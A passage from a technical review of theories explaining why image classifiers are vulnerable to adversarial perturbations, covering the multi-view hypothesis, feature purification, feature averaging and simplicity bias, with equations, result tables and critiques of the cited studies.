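The split ensembles do well partly because their eight members together still receive every channel. The averaged ensembles do lose information, and their accuracy drops more when fewer values remain, from 0.4 points in the last row to 6.7 in the first. The original image has only 3,072 values, so an eighth of a wide layer can contain more values than the image. Each channel also covers the whole image, so removing most channels doesn't remove a feature such as the wheels. Much of this test may therefore show only that wide layers are redundant.

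The first row contains the best evidence for views. Single networks had similarly low accuracy in both versions (69.21% after splitting and 68.85% after averaging), but the split ensemble was more than five points more accurate than the averaged one. Different eighths of the channels must therefore contain different useful information, and each eighth is enough for a network to classify most images correctly. This resembles the views in the multi-view hypothesis, although the groups of channels are not recognisable as object parts such as wheels or headlights.

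### Looking for views in a single photograph

Allen-Zhu and Li also made heat maps of the parts of car photographs that ten ResNet-34 networks relied on, and different networks relied on different parts. The hypothesis predicts this, but they show only a few photographs and don't count how often the networks differ. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes similar heat maps of aeroplanes, with the nose highlighted in some and the tail in others. These maps all come from one trained network, so they support the claim that images contain several useful regions, but not the claim that networks miss some of them.

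Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, show how much a heat map can depend on the method that produces it. They applied several methods to one network's prediction for one photograph of a cat, and some highlighted the eyes, some the nose and some the ears. They propose counting views instead, with a method called Minimal Sufficient Views:

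1. Divide the image into 16 regions, and blank out the one that matters least to the network's score for its chosen class.
2. Divide what remains and repeat, until blanking out any further region would change the network's answer. The part that is left is one view.
3. Blank out that view in the original image and search the rest for another. Stop when the rest no longer produces the same answer.

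The procedure found six views in the cat image, including an ear, the stripes on the cat's body, and an eye with the stripes around it. It runs on each image separately, but it often found similar views in different images of the same class, such as black dots on red for ladybirds.

The number of views is closely related to accuracy. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of images with one view, 80.8% of those with two, and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Kawano and colleagues also found that ranking many different networks by their average number of views gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This may be partly because a large, typical cat is easy to classify and also leaves more cat visible after masking. But average confidence predicted a network's accuracy less well than the number of views did, so easy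 images and confident networks probably don't fully explain the relationship.

This is the most direct evidence that photographs contain several sufficient features, although Kawano and colleagues say that their views have "no direct relation" to those of Allen-Zhu and Li. A cat's left and right eyes can count as two views in their method, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model they would presumably be one feature that appears twice. One ordinary network used six views of one cat. That rules out a literal reading of the two-feature model, in which a network learns one view per class, but not a version in which it learns six views out of ten. The method can't measure how many views a network has missed, because it uses the network's own answers to test whether a view is sufficient.

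### Do different seeds learn different features?

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested this by reusing trained networks for a new task. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, joined the outputs of their last hidden layers, and trained a linear classifier on the combined outputs to identify species in the iNaturalist photographs. If every seed led to the same features, combining the outputs would not help the classifier.

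| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% |
| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% |

Four separately trained networks did much better on the new task than one, and ten reached 49.65%. The wide network, which avoids the problems of joint training, gained less than a point, though it had four times as many parameters as the four networks combined. On ImageNet itself, the wide network did slightly better than the four. Zhang and Bottou conclude that each seed leads to somewhat different features, and that the extra features add little on the original task but a lot on a new one. Their explanation, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's, is that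 training doesn't tend to accumulate features that bring no further improvement on the training data. These results are strong evidence for the claim about networks, but they don't show that any one of the features is enough to identify a class.

Changing only the seed also produces fairly little variety between networks. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of networks and found that those differing only in their initial weights made the most similar errors. Errors were less correlated when the training methods differed more, and least correlated when the networks had been trained on different datasets.

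A direct comparison of the features in two networks would be more informative, but the tools for it are sensitive to the seed. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to list the features another network represents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that retraining one with a new seed reproduced 92% of a list of 512 features, but only 55% of a list of 32,768. A difference between two networks' lists could therefore come from the tool rather than from the networks.

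Jordan's 60,000 networks provide a harder test of the two-view model, although Jordan doesn't discuss views. Suppose two test images each show a car with only its headlights visible. If half the networks have learned headlights and the other half have learned wheels, the first half will get both images right and the second half will get both wrong. If the errors were independent, with half the networks still getting each image right, only a quarter would get both right.

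Jordan found that the errors were almost exactly independent. If errors were independent, 21.97% of networks would classify both of the images mentioned earlier correctly, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. The networks had an average accuracy of 94.42%, so if all their errors came from missing one of two views, about 1,100 test images would be single-view samples. About 60,000 pairs of these images would belong to the same class, and every pair should depart from independence by 25 percentage points.

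Real networks therefore don't divide into those that recognize cars by their wheels and those that recognize them by their headlights. The multi-view hypothesis could still hold if each class has many overlapping views and each view determines the classification of only a few images. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory allows more than two views per class, but with so many, a view would be a much finer feature than a car part that a person could name.

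## How can clean training learn the right features and still be fragile?

Attacks also succeed on images whose views the network has learned, such as a car with its wheels in plain sight, and missing views can't explain this. Two theories attribute these attacks to other features mixed into the weights of the neuron that detects the wheels. Under feature purification, the neuron also responds very faintly to thousands of other features. Under feature averaging, it responds equally to several features of a class and doesn't distinguish between them. In both theories, the network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but an attack can succeed even when no view is missing.

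### Inputs built from a few features out of many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, used a different model of the data from the one behind the multi-view hypothesis. There are $d$ possible features, and each input has the form

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

- $M$ is a $d \times d$ matrix whose columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ are the features. They have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
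- $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. About $k$ of its $d$ entries are non-zero. Most of these have a size of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and they can be positive or negative, so $Mz$ has a length of about 1.
- $\xi$ is random noise, which can be longer than $Mz$.

So $k$ is the number of features active in one input, up to a constant factor. (In the multi-view model, $k$ was the number of classes.) The theory requires $k$ to be slightly smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.

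There are two classes, and the active features vote for one or the other:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^*_j z_j\Big),$$

where every $w^*_j$ has a size of about 1. No single feature decides the class, so these features are not views.

A linear classifier could add up all $d$ votes, but this would also add up the noise in all $d$ directions, which can overwhelm the signal. A network can do better by giving each feature its own neuron, with a threshold of about half of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The noise in any one direction is too weak to reach the threshold, so the neurons for absent features output zero.

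We should therefore expect clean training to find the individual features, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it does. As in the multi-view model, chance differences in the initial weights determine which feature a neuron learns to detect, but here there are enough neurons that each feature is detected by at least one.

### A faint mixture in every neuron

The neurons aren't quite pure. After clean training, a typical neuron that detects feature $j$ has weights of roughly

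$$w \approx M_j + v, \qquad v = \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'},$$

leaving out constants and the overall scale. The vector $v$ is the dense mixture. It contains almost all of the $d$ features, each with a weight of only about $k/d$.

On a clean input, the mixture's response is

$$\langle v, x\rangle = \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} z_{j'} + \langle v, \xi\rangle.$$

Only about $k$ terms of the sum are non-zero. Each is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in size and their signs are mixed, so they add up to about $\sqrt{k} \times 1/\sqrt{k} = 1$. The noise term is about as large as the first term, or smaller. The mixture's response to a clean input is therefore about $k/d$ times the length of the input.

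Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $\tau$ that points along $v$. The mixture consists of about $d$ perpendicular pieces of length $k/d$, so its total length is $\sqrt{d} \times k/d = k/\sqrt{d}$, and

$$\langle v, \delta\rangle = \tau\,\|v\| \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt{d}}\,\tau.$$

Per unit of length, the perturbation affects the mixture $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a clean input does, or 100 times as much if $d$ is 10,000. The clean input contains few of the features in the mixture, and their contributions partly cancel, whereas the perturbation contains a tiny amount of every feature, always with the sign that adds to the total.

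A factor of 100 in one neuron is not enough by itself to produce a wrong answer. The attack works because the active neurons all contain nearly the same mixture, so the perturbation moves them together. Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 50$, that each feature has one neuron, and that constants don't matter.

| Size of response | Clean input, length about 1 | Perturbation, length 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
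| One active neuron, its own feature | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| One active neuron, dense mixture | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 50 active neurons, dense mixtures | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The network's clean output has a magnitude of about 1, because the 50 votes of 0.14 partly cancel. A perturbation only 4% as long as the signal can therefore reduce it to zero. The neurons for absent features contribute nothing, since 0.02 is well below their threshold of 0.07.

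If the neurons were pure, the same perturbation would change the output by only $50 \times 0.0004 = 0.02$. The attacker would have to weaken the 50 active features directly, which would take a perturbation of length 0.14, three and a half times as long.

The attack direction, $\sum_j w^*_j M_j$, depends on the data and not on the network's initial weights. The same perturbation therefore works against independently trained networks, as many real adversarial examples do. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the clean-trained network's robust accuracy is close to zero even with unlimited training examples, very long training and a penalty on large weights.

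### How training adds the mixture and removes it

When a neuron fires on an input, gradient descent adds a small multiple of $y\,x$ to its weights. The part of this update that lies along the attack direction is

$$y\,\Big\langle \sum_j w^*_j M_j,\; x\Big\rangle = \Big|\sum_j w^*_j z_j\Big| + \text{noise}.$$

The first term can't be negative, because the label is the sign of that sum, and the noise averages to zero. Training therefore keeps adding to the mixture. With photographs, when a wheel neuron fires on a car, gradient descent strengthens its response to wheels and, slightly, to whatever else in the picture goes with cars. Different pictures add different features, so the neuron ends up responding slightly to all of them.

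Clean training does little to remove the mixture, since clean inputs barely activate it. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that even a network that started with pure neurons would acquire mixtures. The features are at right angles and the neurons outnumber them, so the cause isn't crowding, as it is in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Adversarial training reverses the sign of the update. The attacker's perturbation is $\delta = -\tau y \sum_j w^*_j M_j / \sqrt{d}$, so the update now adds $y(x + \delta)$, and its average component along the attack direction becomes

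$$\Big|\sum_j w^*_j z_j\Big| - \tau\sqrt{d}.$$

In the example, this is about $1 - 4 = -3$. Each step now removes more of the mixture than the clean part of the input adds. Once the mixture is gone, attacks in this direction have little effect, and an attacker has to change the features that are in the image.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training makes a clean-trained network almost perfectly robust while changing its weights by a vanishingly small fraction. Clean training had already found nearly the right features, so adversarial training doesn't have to find new ones. The proof covers training with a simple one-step attack, and the resulting network withstands every perturbation of the same length as those used in training.

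The theorem doesn't show that the two networks differ greatly in robustness at realistic values of $k$. The clean-trained network fails at perturbations of length $1/k^{0.5+10c}$ or more, and the adversarially trained one withstands perturbations of length up to $1/k^{0.5+c}$, where $c$ is an unspecified small constant. With $c = 0.01$ and $k = 1{,}000$, these lengths differ by less than a factor of two, though their ratio grows without limit as $k$ does.

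### Feature purification in real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory on CIFAR-10. After clean training, a ResNet-34 had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under each of four attacks. They then compared adversarial training from random weights with adversarial training from the clean-trained network. The table shows the results for the two $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which used seven steps of PGD.

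| Budget and starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, random | 82.3% | 61.4% |
| 4/255, clean-trained | 83.9% | 61.9% |
| 8/255, random | 71.6% | 45.7% |
| 8/255, clean-trained | 73.7% | 46.0% |

Starting from the clean-trained network gave two points better clean accuracy and about the same robustness. This fits the claim that clean training finds mostly the right features, although the additional training might also explain the gain.

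A more specific prediction is that adversarial training changes each neuron only a little. To test it one layer at a time, Allen-Zhu and Li:

1. trained a ResNet-34 adversarially and froze its early layers;
2. gave the later layers new random weights and trained them on clean images;
3. trained the later layers adversarially.

After the second step, robust accuracy was 0% again, even though the early layers came from a robust network. The third step restored it to over 42%. Most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after the third step, and in a very different direction from their random starting weights.

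This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Allen-Zhu and Li ended the third step as soon as the network's accuracy matched that of the original robust network. They note that with longer training the weights could change too much for the comparison, and two neurons could even swap places. The experiment shows that a small change is enough to make a layer robust, but adversarial training may normally change the weights more than that.

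If clean-trained networks contain dense mixtures, adversarial perturbations against them should consist of many features, and those against robust networks should consist of few. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested this prediction by rebuilding both kinds of perturbation from the features of a robust network. The perturbations against clean-trained networks needed more features.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards the theory. An attack follows the network's gradient, which is a combination of the network's first-layer features, so an attack on a robust network should be easy to rebuild from robust features. Allen-Zhu and Li did check that robust features can reproduce both kinds of perturbation almost exactly, so the result isn't due to robust features being unable to represent one kind, but this check doesn't remove the bias that comes from the gradient.

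Zhou and Pei later used dense mixtures for a different purpose, to explain why adversarial training might lose views.

### Feature averaging

In feature purification, a neuron has one main feature and a faint mixture of others. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case in which the neuron has no main feature.

Their data form $K$ clusters, whose centres are at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the label gives only the class. For example, the class "vehicle" might contain separate clusters of cars, ships and aeroplanes. A cluster's centre is enough to identify the class, so each centre is a view, and every data point is a single-view sample. With so many single-view samples, a network has to learn every view, and in this model it does. But every neuron for the vehicle class learns the average of the car, ship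 and aeroplane centres.

To see why the average is fragile, suppose that the centres have length 1, and write $x_j$ for the amount of centre $j$ in the input. The network then computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} x_j\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} x_j\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the two classes, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class. An input at the centre of a positive cluster has $f = 1$. The attacker subtracts 0.01 from each of the 50 positive amounts and adds 0.01 to each of the 50 negative ones. Both sums become 0.5, so $f$ falls to zero, and any further push in this direction produces the wrong class. The length of this perturbation is only $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

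In general, the attack needs a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters, $K$, grows. A classifier that assigned each input to the nearest centre would be much harder to fool. The centres are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the attacker would have to move the input about halfway, a distance of 0.71, however many clusters there were.

### Why the neurons learn an average

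The growth rule from the multi-view model, in which a neuron's response $a$ grows by $\eta\, C\, a^{q-1}$ at each step, helps explain this result. An ordinary ReLU neuron corresponds to $q = 1$ instead of $q = 4$, so each response grows by the same amount whatever its size. If the responses to two clusters start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second is at 0.999 when the first reaches 1.

This requires every neuron to be active on every cluster of its class, and the clusters to influence its weights about equally. Li and colleagues prove both. If the initial weights are small enough, the first training step activates each neuron on all the training points of its class. After that, the network classifies all the training points with nearly equal confidence, so no cluster influences the weights much more than another.

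Ignoring constants, the proof requires at least $K^{10}$ dimensions, which is ten billion for ten clusters. But in simulations with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the neurons also learned averages. An exact average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with each of them, and the simulated neurons came close to this. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 made no difference. Small initial weights and a small learning rate did matter, and Li and colleagues conclude that averaging depends on both.

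Fragility itself doesn't depend on small initial weights. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, had already studied two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data, without assuming anything about the initial weights or the number of neurons. They rely on an earlier result about what happens if training continues indefinitely after the network has fitted the data. The weights then approach a solution of a particular problem, which is to classify every training point by a fixed margin with weights that are as small as possible. (The solution need not be the best one, only one that small adjustments don't improve.)

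Frei and colleagues prove that every such solution classifies new points correctly but is fragile. A single perturbation, along the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's, changes the answer for almost every test point. They also construct a robust network for the same data by giving each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive on points from other clusters. Gradient descent doesn't find this network, even though the architecture it trains can represent it.

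*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved a similar result for attacks on the training points. Frei and colleagues later extended it to test points and to training sets with more examples than dimensions.

The exact average is therefore one way a ReLU network can be fragile on clustered data, and Li and colleagues show when it arises. Frei and colleagues' result is more general but gives less information about the weights.

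### Labels for the clusters

If a network averages features because the labels don't distinguish them, finer labels should help. Li and colleagues prove that they do in their model. They label each point with its cluster, train a network to predict the cluster, and add up the probabilities of all the clusters in each class. The label "ship" now raises only the ship output and lowers the outputs for cars and aeroplanes, so each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

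Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the cluster almost perfectly and is still fragile, so finer labels don't guarantee robustness. The network is fragile because each of its neurons combines one centre with the sum of all the centres in the same class. Gradient descent happens not to reach this solution when it has the finer labels.

To test the theory on real images, they merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the last five into another. They passed the images through CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and trained a two-layer network on its output. With two labels, each neuron's weights were more similar to all five categories in its own class than to those in the other, as the theory predicts. But the cosine similarities were below 0.2, compared with about 0.45 in the simulations, so the averaging was much weaker. With ten labels, each output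 aligned mainly with one category.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained some networks on all ten labels and others on two labels, merging the classes in the same way, and tested both on the two-class task under PGD. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust on both datasets and on the synthetic clusters.

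The comparison supports the theory, but training on ten labels is far from enough to make a network robust. Nearly every CIFAR-10 classifier trains on ten labels, including the clean-trained network on RobustBench whose robust accuracy is 0.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may also combine many local features within a class, which the class label can't separate. If so, labels for parts such as wheels and headlights should help. Their paper cites two studies in which part labels substantially improved robustness. These local features are the closest that the theory of feature averaging comes to views in the original sense.

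### When clean training is already enough

Allen-Zhu and Li remark that it is easy to find data, including some mixtures of Gaussian clusters, on which clean training gives the best possible robustness. Frei and colleagues prove that clean training gives a fragile network on data that are also a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The two statements are compatible because the outcome depends on the number of clusters.

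The averaged network withstands perturbations up to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the total number of clusters. With one cluster in each of the two classes, there is nothing to average, and the network withstands perturbations up to 0.71, the limit for any classifier. With 20 clusters it withstands only 0.22, and with 100 only 0.1, while the limit is still 0.71. By Frei and colleagues' theorem, the network is fragile only when there are many clusters, with a substantial share in each class.

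The activation function matters as well. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and the two class labels but replaced ReLU with a polynomial version,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle x, w\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{\,p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$, this activation is an ordinary ReLU. With a larger $p$, a neuron responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. In an experiment with ten clusters, the neurons learned only the two class averages when $p = 1$, and all ten centres when $p = 3$. The network with $p = 3$ was much more robust. Min and Vidal conjectured that this would happen in general, and Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU in a slightly simpler network.

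In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that for any $p$ above 2, clean training finds a classifier that withstands perturbations of almost 0.71. The proof assumes tight clusters, small initial weights and a squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy.

The condition $p > 2$ fits the growth rule. With $p = 2$, a neuron's response to each cluster grows in proportion to its current strength, so the ratio between responses stays the same. Above 2, the stronger response pulls further ahead, and each neuron settles on the cluster it was closest to at the start. The same winner-take-all competition makes networks miss views in the multi-view model, where a network stops learning after one view because it can already classify most images. In the clustered data, a neuron that has learned one cluster can't classify the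 points in another, so training continues until some neuron has learned each centre. The competition can therefore lose views or keep them separate, depending on whether they appear together in one image.

The table lists the assumptions that change the result for clustered data. In each row, the other assumptions are those of the fragile case.

| Assumption | Fragile after clean training | Robust after clean training |
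|---|---|---|
| Clusters in each class | many | one |
| Activation function | ReLU | polynomial ReLU with $p > 2$ |
| Labels | class only | one for each cluster |

Adding layers doesn't seem to solve the problem. On data with 20 clusters, Min and Vidal found that a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were also far from the best possible robustness. The polynomial network with $p = 3$ came close.

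In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse-data setting, neurons do specialise, because each has a threshold that rises during training and keeps the neuron inactive for most features. But small mixtures of other features remain in each neuron, and these are enough to make the network fragile.

It is less clear how much the polynomial activation would help with photographs. Min and Vidal (2024) trained two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, so that each digit was a hidden cluster. Robustness increased with $p$, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. They got similar results with photographs of 256 kinds of object grouped into ten arbitrary classes, but they trained the network on features from a pretrained ResNet instead of the images.

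However, if the theory applied directly to the MNIST network, its neurons would have learned individual digits, and they did not. Min and Vidal found only that the neurons' responses were more varied than those in a ReLU network. The polynomial networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already separate the digits, so at least part of their advantage on real data may not come from keeping clusters apart.

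## Do networks prefer views that are easy to learn but fragile?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view model, the views of a class are interchangeable, and which one a network learns depends on chance. Later papers treat the views as unequal. If a faint texture were easier to learn than wheels, a network could classify almost every car by its texture, never learn the wheels, and fail when an attacker erased the texture. The missing view would explain this failure without the need for faint mixtures or averages in the weights.

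This explanation works only if networks neglect difficult views and the easy views are fragile. Experiments on constructed data strongly support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### Three kinds of difficulty

A view can be difficult in at least three ways, and different papers mean different ones:

- Learning speed is how fast gradient descent strengthens the network's response to the view. It depends on how strong the view is, how much of each image it covers, and the activation function.
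- Function complexity is how complicated a rule the network needs to get from the view to the class. Telling swans from bears by colour takes a simple rule, and telling them apart by shape takes a complex one.
- Sample count is how many training images force the network to learn the view, because they show no easier one. In the multi-view model, these are the single-view samples.

The three can interact. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one, so it improves compression only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than that extra length. This saving grows with the number of examples, so networks should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows. Networks did so on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark.

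None of these definitions of difficulty includes robustness to small adversarial perturbations, so a theory has to explain why a view's robustness should correlate with any of these kinds of difficulty.

### A strong, rare feature and a weak, widespread one

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, connect fragility to learning speed. They adapt the multi-view model, which Yuanzhi Li had also co-written, by giving each class $j$ one robust feature $u_j$ and one non-robust feature $v_j$. An image of class $y$ is a list of patches, and each patch shows one of the two:

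$$x_p = \alpha_p\, u_y + \xi_p \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_p = \beta_p\, v_y + \xi_p.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the features and $\xi_p$ is random noise. Li and Li make two assumptions about the strengths:

- The robust feature is much stronger wherever it appears, so $\alpha_p$ is much larger than $\beta_p$.
- The non-robust feature appears in so many more patches that the sum of $\beta_p^3$ over its patches is much larger than the sum of $\alpha_p^3$ over the robust ones.

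In a photograph of a cat, the robust feature might be the ears, which are obvious but fill only a few patches. The non-robust feature might be a texture that covers most of the picture and looks like noise to a person. The attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta_p$ but much smaller than $\alpha_p$, so a perturbation can erase the texture but not the ears.

Every image contains both the robust and the non-robust feature, although the robust one is rare within each image. Either feature is enough to identify the class, so every image is a multi-view sample. Li and Li show that a network can reach almost zero loss on clean images by detecting only the robust features or only the non-robust ones. In the original model, missing a view caused errors on single-view test images, but here a network can miss the robust view without losing any clean accuracy, and the resulting errors appear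 only under attack.

### How the fragile feature wins

The network is the two-layer one from the multi-view model, with an exponent of $q = 3$ in the curved part of its activation function. Let $A$ be a neuron's response to the robust feature of its class and $B$ its response to the non-robust one. Early in clean training, each step changes them by

$$A \leftarrow A + \eta' A^2 \sum_{\text{robust patches}} \alpha_p^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + \eta' B^2 \sum_{\text{non-robust patches}} \beta_p^3,$$

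where $\eta'$ combines the learning rate with the factor $1 - p(y \mid x)$. This is the growth rule from the symmetric model, except that the two features now have different growth factors.

Li and Li also ran a simulation small enough to follow by hand. Each image has 16 patches, and the attacker may change any number in a patch by up to 1.2.

| | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
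| Patches | 1 | 15 |
| Strength in each patch | 2 | 1 |
| Early growth factor | $1 \times 2^3 = 8$ | $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ |
| Strength left after an attack | 0.8 | 0 |

The response to the non-robust feature grows almost twice as fast as the response to the robust one, and the curved activation widens the gap. If both responses start at 0.01, the robust one is only about 0.02 when the non-robust one reaches 1. By then the network classifies the training images correctly, so $\eta'$ is close to zero and the response to the robust feature stops growing.

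The random seed rarely changes which feature the network learns. For the network to learn the robust feature instead of the competing one, its initial response to the robust feature would need to be about 1.9 times as strong (15 divided by 8). With 100 neurons per class, as in the simulation, the strongest initial responses to two features rarely differ by that much.

Li and Li prove that, for large enough dimensions, clean training ends with perfect training accuracy, almost perfect test accuracy and robust accuracy close to zero. The perturbation in their proof replaces the correct class's non-robust feature with another class's in every patch where it appears. An attacker can design this perturbation without seeing the network, so the theorem also helps explain why the same adversarial example often fools several networks.

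### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training multiplies the strength of each feature by the fraction that survives the attack. In slightly simplified notation, the response to the robust feature now follows

$$A \leftarrow A + \eta' A^2 \sum_{\text{robust patches}} \big(\alpha_p (1 - r_A)\big)^3, \qquad r_A = \min\Big\{\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha_p},\; c \sum_s A_s^3\Big\}.$$

The equation for $B$ has the same form, with $\beta_p$ in place of $\alpha_p$. The attack follows the network's gradient, so the fraction removed, $r_A$, depends on how strongly the class's neurons, indexed by $s$, already respond to the feature. The constant $c$ is proportional to the attacker's step size. The attacker can't remove more than the budget allows, however strong the response becomes.

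Training then has two phases:

1. At first the network responds weakly to everything, so its gradient is small and the attack removes little. Training proceeds much as it would on clean images, and the non-robust feature takes the lead.
2. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack removes nearly all of it. The budget of 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1, so $r_B$ approaches 1 and $B$ stops growing. The attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature. Its growth factor may fall from 8 to $0.8^3$, or about 0.5, but never to zero, so it eventually overtakes the non-robust feature.

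In the simulation, the change came at around epoch 150 of 1,000. Before it, the network had perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy under PGD then began to rise.

Li and Li prove that adversarial training produces a network that withstands all perturbations within the budget on almost every test image. This guarantee seems too strong for the model as they define it. Besides weakening the correct class's feature, an attacker could add 1.2 of another class's robust feature to each of the 16 patches. A network that relies on robust features would then receive one patch with 0.8 of the right feature and 16 patches with 1.2 of the wrong one. The attack in their training procedure only lowers the correct class's score, so the network never trains on such images. A PGD test might miss them too, because the activation function is almost flat near zero and gives little gradient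 towards features that are absent. This objection doesn't affect the growth equations, which describe training against the weaker attack.

This theory conflicts with feature purification, in which adversarial training only has to clean up features the network already detects. In Li and Li's model, the network learns the wrong feature during clean training and has to learn another one almost from scratch during adversarial training.

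Li and Li's model also doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the model, every image contains the robust feature, so a network that switches to it should classify clean images as well as before.

### Results on real images

To test the theory on real images, Li and Li needed images that contain only one kind of feature. They took a trained network and, for each original image, searched for a new image that produced nearly the same output in the network's last hidden layer. They called the new images non-robust if the network was cleanly trained and robust if it was adversarially trained. They then trained more networks on ordinary data and measured their accuracy on both sets of images.

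| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on "non-robust" images | Accuracy on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
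| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

In every row, the network did better on the images Li and Li made with a network of the same kind. They conclude that networks mainly learn non-robust features in clean training, and that adversarial training suppresses these features and strengthens robust ones.

Part of this result follows from the method. A cleanly trained network classifies the "non-robust" images correctly, so another cleanly trained network will probably classify them well too, whatever features the two share. The same applies to adversarially trained networks and the "robust" images. The terms "robust" and "non-robust" would be better supported if Li and Li had measured how easily a perturbation erases the features in each set.

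The sizes of the changes are more informative, and they fit suppression of fragile features much better than discovery of a new robust view. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the "non-robust" images from 92% to 11%, about what guessing would give, but raised accuracy on the "robust" images only from 61% to 68%. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests that they do so because every feature an attack can flip adds to the adversarial loss.

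The cleanly trained networks also did far better on the "robust" images than the theory predicts. A network that had learned only the non-robust feature would be guessing and get about 10% right. These networks scored between 45% and 65%, and on SVHN they did almost as well on "robust" images as on "non-robust" ones. They may have learned many robust features, or the "robust" images may still contain non-robust ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that networks trained on image sets of this kind go back to using non-robust features.

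Li and Li also ran an attack experiment with a similar difficulty. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image within the 8/255 budget until a reference network's representation of it resembled that of an image from another class, and then tested a different network on the perturbed image. The table gives the share of dogs that the second network classified as cats.

| Reference network | Clean-trained target | Adversarially trained target |
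|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 80.36% | 15.16% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.58% | 26.00% |

Li and Li take the first column as evidence that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features. But each attack worked best against a target trained the same way as the reference network, which would also happen if similar networks shared weaknesses. An adversarially trained network is also designed so that small perturbations barely change its output, which makes it harder to attack by changing its representation.

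### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and researchers have often credited this simplicity bias for how well networks generalise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the bias can also make a network ignore useful features completely.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible using only that feature. A linear feature has one class on each side of a single threshold. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate across five regions, so the boundary needs four pieces. One of their datasets, LMS-5, has 50 coordinates, of which one is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every point, so each is a view.

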